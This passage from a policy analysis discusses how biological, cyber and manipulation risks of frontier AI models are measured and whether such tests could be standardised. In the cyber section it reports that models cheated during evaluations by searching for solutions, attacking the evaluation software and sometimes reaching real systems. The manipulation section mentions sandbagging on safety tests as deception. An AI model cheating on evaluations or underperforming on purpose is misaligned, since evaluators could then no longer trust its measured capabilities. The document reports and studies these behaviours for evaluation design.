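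Some parts of an evaluation could last that long. The basic design of an uplift study could last for decades, but a particular set of practice networks may soon become too easy. When that happens, it will be obvious because all the scores will be close to 100%.

An outdated test harness is hard to spot because it still produces a score. Suppose a laboratory built its harness for models that could follow only one line of attack at a time, and a new model can coordinate several copies of itself. Different laboratories using the old harness may even agree on the new model's score, but that score will understate what the model can do. If a harmonised standard required that harness, a company could keep its presumption of conformity while the test became steadily less informative.

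The reply therefore holds for only some parts of an evaluation. Drafters could put the study design in the standard and leave the practice networks and harness to a document that is easier to revise, but the standard would then omit much of what determines the result. Researchers can find out how long a test stays useful by running it unchanged on successive models and comparing the results with those from newer tests and stronger elicitation.

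## Measuring biological and chemical weapons risk

Researchers have developed uplift studies furthest in biology. In 2025 they put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks to test whether chatbots made them better at the work. Companies' policies usually cover chemical weapons alongside biological ones, but fewer studies examine chemical weapons.

### From exam questions to an attack

Developers want to know how many more attacks will happen because a model exists. They can't let anyone attempt an attack to find out, so they collect indirect evidence. Tests that more closely resemble a real attack are slower and more expensive.

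Knowledge questions are the quickest to run, since a computer can mark them in minutes. Troubleshooting tests are harder and ask what caused an experiment to go wrong. Both were useful while models did badly, because a model that knows less than a biologist probably can't replace one. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. A high score doesn't show whether the model would be any use to someone with no laboratory experience.

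In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. They may find problems that exam writers didn't think of. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists but can't show whether non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it. Testing that requires an uplift trial, in which participants may answer questions, write plans or do laboratory work.

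Even a perfect laboratory trial would not measure the whole risk of an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway and says that the end-to-end risk is really hard to test. Estimates of how laboratory results affect that risk therefore rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, but no experiment supports that estimate.

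### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. All participants first received four hours of training in using chatbots.

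The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together these resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus and harmless materials. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

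The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The chatbots may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.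 They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, a difference they would have had a 90% chance of detecting with about 75 people in each group. The actual success rates were far lower, and with so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a large relative difference. If five people in the internet group had succeeded, at least thirteen in the chatbot group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on the trial's statistical test. Twelve would not have been enough, even though the chatbot group's success rate would have been more than twice as high.

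Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the base rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The next table gives a similar calculation for success rates, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The trial's own test was slightly stricter.

| True success rate with a chatbot | Compared with 6.6% | Chance that 153 people reveal it | People needed for an 80% chance |
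|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | About 15% | About 2,600 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | About 40% | About 500 |
| 19.7% | 3 times | About 80% | About 160 |

The trial was well suited to detecting a threefold increase in successes but would probably have missed a doubling. If 1,000 beginners attempted the same tasks, a doubling would mean about 66 more successes, which might well matter to someone setting a threshold.

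The trial's confidence interval excludes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models on these tasks. If society had agreed to act only at a fivefold uplift, the result would have been close to decisive for those models. But the interval includes a twofold uplift, so the trial can't show whether the models were above or below a threshold set there. The finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a model doubling a beginner's chances of success or reducing them.

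The base rate is also useful. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them, and both predictions were too high. Researchers planning another trial can now use the base rate to choose a large enough sample, or they can choose tasks that more people finish.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, all on a screen, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. A company required to run "an uplift trial" could get very different results depending on which of the two designs it chose.

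Many people attributed the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and can't easily get from text. If they are right, novices' lack of this skill will protect the public even when models are much better. The laboratory trial gives this view some support, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and its findings suggest that a lack of manual skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which is a computational problem and needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task,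 so the others seemed to lack practical skill. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, so as many as 41% of those may have had enough practical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, although a new trial wouldn't necessarily find a large uplift, because people who received good advice might have failed later for other reasons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The success rate in the cell task fits their argument, because Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult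 for people without a mentor, but the very low completion rate for the whole sequence fits it less well.

### Trials with newer models

No results from a laboratory trial of 2026 models appear to be public yet. In the newer studies, participants mostly write plans, which experts then grade.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a very large uplift study with 527 non-experts and a pre-release model. They decided beforehand that an uplift would count as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised plans they had written without the model. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard. The uplift for chemical and biological weapons did not, even though graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the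 chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones.

Fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from choosing them to suit its results. Other developers could copy this method, but they might not accept the numbers. A model that greatly helps people to write a plan but not to revise one would pass, and another company could reasonably decide that it shouldn't. After the study, the developers trained the model on the radiological weaknesses and changed its filters, and it stayed below the threshold in a retest. This is encouraging, but they had prepared the model for weaknesses they already knew about.

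Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the limits of small trials. The company asked beginners to plan the reconstruction of a virus, some with its Beam model and some with a rival model, Kimi K3. It acknowledges that the study had few participants and an outlier, and that its results were not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to beginners. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because a small trial without a significant result can't rule out a large effect, and a comparison between two models can't show how much either helps beginners beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

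METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research. Anthropic found in 2026 that PhD-level biologists wrote significantly better protocols with a model than with the internet alone, although its graders found none of the plans fully viable.

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial later finds a problem, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but only on models it still controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, anyone can keep a copy, and RAND found that removing the safeguards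 from such models was cheap and easy.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers can't wait for a perfect trial, so they need a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Suppose a company must add safeguards if a model at least doubles a beginner's chance of success, which is an uplift of two or more. One rule is to add safeguards only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift is above two. Another is to add them unless the whole interval is below two. The 2025 laboratory trial gave an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a company following the first rule would not add safeguards and a company following the second would, even though the data and threshold are the same.

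A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is using the second rule. OpenAI did so in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic uses similar language in its July 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a CB-1 model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

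This is a sensible rule when a mistake could kill many people. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better trials, because a narrower interval might free them from expensive safeguards. Under the first rule, a company could avoid safeguards by running trials too small to detect an effect.

But a "High" or CB-1 label is a poor measurement, because the model may be dangerous or the tests may be too weak to show that it isn't. Standards drafters therefore can't check a new test against these labels, as they could against known quantities. The rule also doesn't state how much confidence is enough to rule something out, though complete certainty is impossible, and it doesn't put a number on "significantly help".

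The threshold also becomes less informative over time. Once a company has placed one model above CB-1, it will almost certainly place more capable successors there too, and the difficult decision becomes whether they reach CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, reports that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach may be a more honest use of the evidence, but a standard based on it would be as open to interpretation as the Code.

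### What developers share and what they keep secret

Developers agree on a fair amount about how to assess these risks. Gupta and colleagues found that their safety frameworks largely focus on whether a model gives non-experts expert-level help that is reliable enough to produce and deploy a weapon. The types of test also overlap. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported virology tasks, biology benchmarks, an uplift trial and red-teaming, including some with CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing. Uplift trials were rare in mid-2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with one. That trial used groups of eight to ten people.

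A standard could probably include a vocabulary and a list of test types now, but it couldn't include thresholds, because each developer sets its own. The content of the tests raises a problem that product standards seldom have.

Unlike the method for drop-testing a bicycle helmet, the grading criteria for a weapons-risk test can be dangerous to publish. Reflection's graders checked each plan for 14 things it would need to work in a laboratory, and a published list of them would help an attacker correct his own plan. Publishing even harmless exam questions is a problem, because developers may end up training models on them, which would make the scores meaningless.

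A harmonised standard has to be public and specific enough to rule out arbitrary choices. Drafters who include the test questions and grading rules publish hazardous information, but without those details two laboratories can follow the same standard and use quite different tests.

One partial answer is to standardise the reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria, developed with 23 experts, for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests, and provides a three-page template for developers. Readers can then judge whether a report has enough detail to assess the test, without necessarily seeing the questions. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report has yet met all the criteria.

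Researchers can also test with harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues could publish their tasks, pass marks and analysis code because nobody in the trial handled anything dangerous. However, drawing conclusions about a real attack from such a test requires more assumptions.

The third possibility is for a trusted body to keep the tests and run them for everyone. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share details with chosen organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab might also take on this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies whose models it might test could supply up to two-thirds of its funding.

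A secret test would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of conformity, even if an independent body held it, because hardly anyone except the authorities could see the test to challenge it.

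## Measuring cyber attack risk

Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a computer network by letting it attack a simulated company's network. This harms no one, takes hours or days instead of weeks, and usually produces a result that a computer can check. Biologists, by contrast, have to rely on harmless viruses and written plans. Cyber attack risk therefore has the most objective tests and is the best candidate for a test-method standard.

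### How a computer keeps score

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated system, and to reach it the model has to exploit a weakness, for instance in a website or a compiled program. A short script then compares the model's answer with the original. Nobody could plausibly guess the sequence, so a match shows that the model obtained it, and no expert has to rate the attack.

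The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 95 narrow tasks of this sort at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

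In tests of vulnerability discovery, the model has to find a flaw in real software, such as a browser, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. The evaluator runs the exploit against a copy of the software to see whether it works. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day. Some benchmarks supply a known flaw instead of having the model find one. One of these, ExploitBench, has 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ExploitBench's grading software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

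A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The model has to chain dozens of steps together, as real intruders do.

However, a model can get a correct flag by cheating, which AISI defines as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted this some of the time, and a few models have reached real systems during tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result.

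On one ExploitBench task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model failed to exploit the flaw being tested but took control using a different one it recalled. This result may reflect recall more than an ability to develop exploits. People therefore still have to read transcripts, although deciding whether a model broke a written rule is probably easier than deciding whether a beginner's plan for making a virus would work.

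### A 32-step attack

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). The model starts with network access but no passwords. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so a model that gets stuck partway still receives a score.

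In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI published results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

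Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 it runs from about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower also suggests a real improvement, but an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. A standard with a pass mark would have to require far more attempts than AISI makes and specify which checkpoint counts.

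A standard would also have to limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model can use per attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

Objective tests can also give different impressions of the same model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and that only a few models had finished it before. But it didn't produce a full exploit in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while leading American models managed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Attacking a badly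 protected network and writing a browser exploit are different skills, so any single figure for "cyber capability" depends on how much weight each one gets.

### How fast the tests wear out

AISI also measures the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means AISI expects the model to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its narrow suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

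In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI is unsure whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

These estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. But the February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

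If the length doubles every *d* months, a length *L* grows to *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The table applies this formula to Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The results are not forecasts, since AISI warns that its curve is not a fixed law.

| Time since the start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 3 years, a typical drafting cycle | 6 hours | 54 hours |
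| 4 years, the average under the Commission's proposed reform | 17 hours | 317 hours |

A committee that relied on the slower estimate would choose tasks far too short for the models on the market when its standard came out. Even the faster estimate understated progress. It implied that models would need about two years from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to reach the longest tasks in AISI's suite, which take up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of these tasks on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, but that could explain only a small part of the gap between the predicted and actual times.

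AISI can still calculate a task length for new models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. Without the token limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. A standard would probably need a similar limit so that laboratories could compare their results, but the limit makes every model look less capable than it would be for an attacker who could afford more tokens.

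A test that has become too easy for new models would class them all as dangerous, which at least errs on the side of caution. But a company can't use it to tell when its model has progressed from attacking weak networks to attacking strong ones, which is when the company would need better safeguards.

### From a practice network to real damage

AISI's ranges have no security staff watching for intruders and lack defensive software that real companies often use. A model also loses no points for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

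The obvious remedy is to add defenders to the tests. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND comparison of AI agents with people, argue that tests now need this level of realism. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. That dependence is a problem for a standard, because two laboratories with different defenders could get different results for the same model. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and automatic detection of intruders. Software defenders would be easier to copy between laboratories than human ones, but they would need updating as real defences changed.

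Many capability tests also run with safeguards switched off or relaxed, as the eight-week biology trial did, and this can greatly change the results. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under OpenAI's normal restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for approved security professionals. The 92% figure is relevant if an attacker steals the model or gets around its restrictions, while 2.4% is more realistic for a member of the public who asks directly.

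It is also hard to know who the attacker will be. A range tests a model working alone, with a harness that specialists built. A beginner might not know how to set up the harness or what to attack, while an experienced team could help the model whenever it got stuck. The biology trials dealt with this by measuring uplift. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones can't replace an uplift measurement, because it doesn't show how many attackers could do the work themselves or how much a model would improve their chances.

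The ability to find security flaws is as useful to defenders as it is to attackers. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers used models to look for faults in AISI's own systems, and OpenAI had Astra write patches for the flaws it discovered. Test scores don't measure whether an attacker or a defender would use a flaw first, so they can't show whether a model makes networks less safe overall. That depends largely on how long defenders have better tools than attackers. Their lead may be short, because AISI found that the recent open-weight models it tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

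Leaving defenders out of tests makes the danger look larger than it is, and tight token budgets make it look smaller, but nobody can yet say which error is bigger.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

Twice in 2026, OpenAI had to make a decision based on results like these. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, a model at the High level could enable working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. The same summary reports that scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another model that November.

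In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyber risk for the first time, describing the decision as a precaution. It assessed the High level using its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws. By September it had retired both because its models had become too good at them.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it went further and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two criteria, either of which is enough:

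- Without human intervention, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

A "hardened" system is one that its owner has set up to resist attack. OpenAI's published evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected it had seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

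Tests on real products provided more persuasive evidence. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and did not let the supervising experts give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

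Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also examined Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents in its tests on real products. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. But both of OpenAI's criteria depend on the term, and someone who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High.

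Someone with all of OpenAI's published evidence could still be unsure whether the model meets the criterion. The evidence covers one browser and one operating system, but the criterion requires "many" critical systems. A strict reader might even ask whether telling the model to try again on the official release counts as human intervention. OpenAI responsibly withheld the product names and configurations because some systems may remain unpatched, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without them.

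OpenAI's classification may still be right. An attack on a major browser within two days, with hardly any help, is alarming, and treating Astra as Critical was the safer decision. Another evaluator could have agreed with OpenAI, but could not have derived the classification from the published criteria.

### What a test method could contain now

A standard could already define the vocabulary and set rules for running a test. It would require evaluators to generate flags at random, state which checkpoint and harness they used, run enough attempts to reach a stated margin of error, and check transcripts for cheating. If they test with known vulnerabilities, they would choose ones made public after the model's training cutoff. AISI and OpenAI already do much of this, so drafters would mostly write down existing practice.

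Such a standard could require companies to report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts and the token budget, so it wouldn't need to choose between ten attempts and fifty. Alder and Birch, the two companies with identical models, would then get roughly the same curve from the same tasks, and the AI Office could decide which point on it matters.

The standard should not include the tasks themselves, because they become obsolete within months and publishing them would compromise them, as it would the biology questions. The standard could specify how to replace them. A laboratory would run the old and new tasks on the same models for a while to work out how the scores relate, much as examination boards do when they change a test. Someone would still have to keep the tasks secret and replace them faster than any European standard has ever been revised.

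Cyber ranges with active defenders aren't ready for a standard. Even the scoring of long attacks is still under development. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a scoring scheme for them, but it is only at version 0.5.

A threshold will take longer to standardise. Drafters could define "hardened" more precisely, for example as the current official release with all default protections switched on. They could also replace "many" with a number, but they could not derive that number from test results. A standard that set a method without a threshold could still give companies a presumption of conformity for how they test their models, as long as it stated clearly that it covered only testing.

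## Measuring harmful manipulation

Researchers and lawmakers still disagree about what harmful manipulation is, whereas evaluators of cyber attacks at least agree on what a break-in is. Experiments on persuasion are nevertheless larger and more precise than any biology trial.

### Persuasion, deception and exploitation

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and someone instructs a chatbot to turn voters against it. The chatbot might tell them, correctly, that the last line cost twice as much as planned, which is persuasion. It might claim, falsely, that the tram will force the hospital to close, which is deception. If it learns that a voter who lives alone is afraid of burglars, it might exploit that vulnerability by hinting that trams bring them. If it talks to 200,000 voters in the month before the vote, it could change the result even if each conversation has only a small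 effect.

The Code's definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers all of this. The risk is that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are whole populations or a few people who make important decisions. The definition lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods. The glossary doesn't define "distortion", so it's unclear whether the true statement about costs counts. It defines deception so broadly that the term includes a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

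Researchers' definitions also differ. *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) cites a definition of persuasion that covers any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, and an account of manipulation based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. It treats manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because the attempt itself disrespects the person.

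The AI Act's ban on manipulative practices, in Article 5, applies only if a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm, though the provider need not have intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Recital 29, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the harm may accumulate over time. A lie about the hospital that nobody believes would therefore probably not fall under Article 5, though Google DeepMind would count it as harmful manipulation.

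### Chatbots against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

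The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger the models' effect was. The margins of error are about 1.5 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
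| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, 4.1 points below the models', but the increase may have been due to chance.

The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The models normally answered almost at once with about 290 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. With the restriction, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly didn't notice which claims were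 false.

Two evaluators could accept all of Hackenburg and colleagues' figures and still disagree about whether the experiment measured manipulation, because they define manipulation differently. One might consider thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour rational persuasion, because they consist of arguments and evidence. The other might see them as bypassing people's judgement, because hardly anyone can check claims at that speed.

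In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Each was paired with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Akbulut and colleagues summarise two large political studies from 2025 that also found information to be persuasive. Hackenburg's group found that facts did more to persuade people than personalising messages or using larger models. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But another research group found a clear benefit from tailoring messages to people's psychology, so it remains unclear how much weight an evaluator should give to the personalised targeting in the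 Code's definition.

### When manipulative tactics don't help

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topic was public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

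In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model given manipulative instructions contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other model. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two models was not significant. Participants who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

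An evaluator therefore can't infer how much influence a model has by counting its manipulative phrases. Measuring influence doesn't isolate manipulation either, because the result includes the effect of the model's honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference. The variation by country is awkward for a European standard, because Poland is the only EU country in any of these experiments.

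The measured effect also depends on the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the models with a non-political chat, whereas Akbulut and colleagues compared theirs with cards that already argued for one side. The same model would probably look more persuasive in the first design. A company that had to report "the effect on opinion" could choose whichever comparison showed a smaller effect.

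### From a changed opinion to harm

These experiments measure a capability that someone could use harmfully, much as a cyber range does. The outcome they record, a larger donation to a children's charity, is not a harm, and ethics rules prevent researchers from causing a serious one. To estimate the harm, an evaluator needs information that a single conversation can't provide.

The first is how long the effect lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rerated the proposals five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to one indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers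 had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An effect that fades within months could still decide a tram vote the following Sunday, but it is less likely to change a city's politics permanently.

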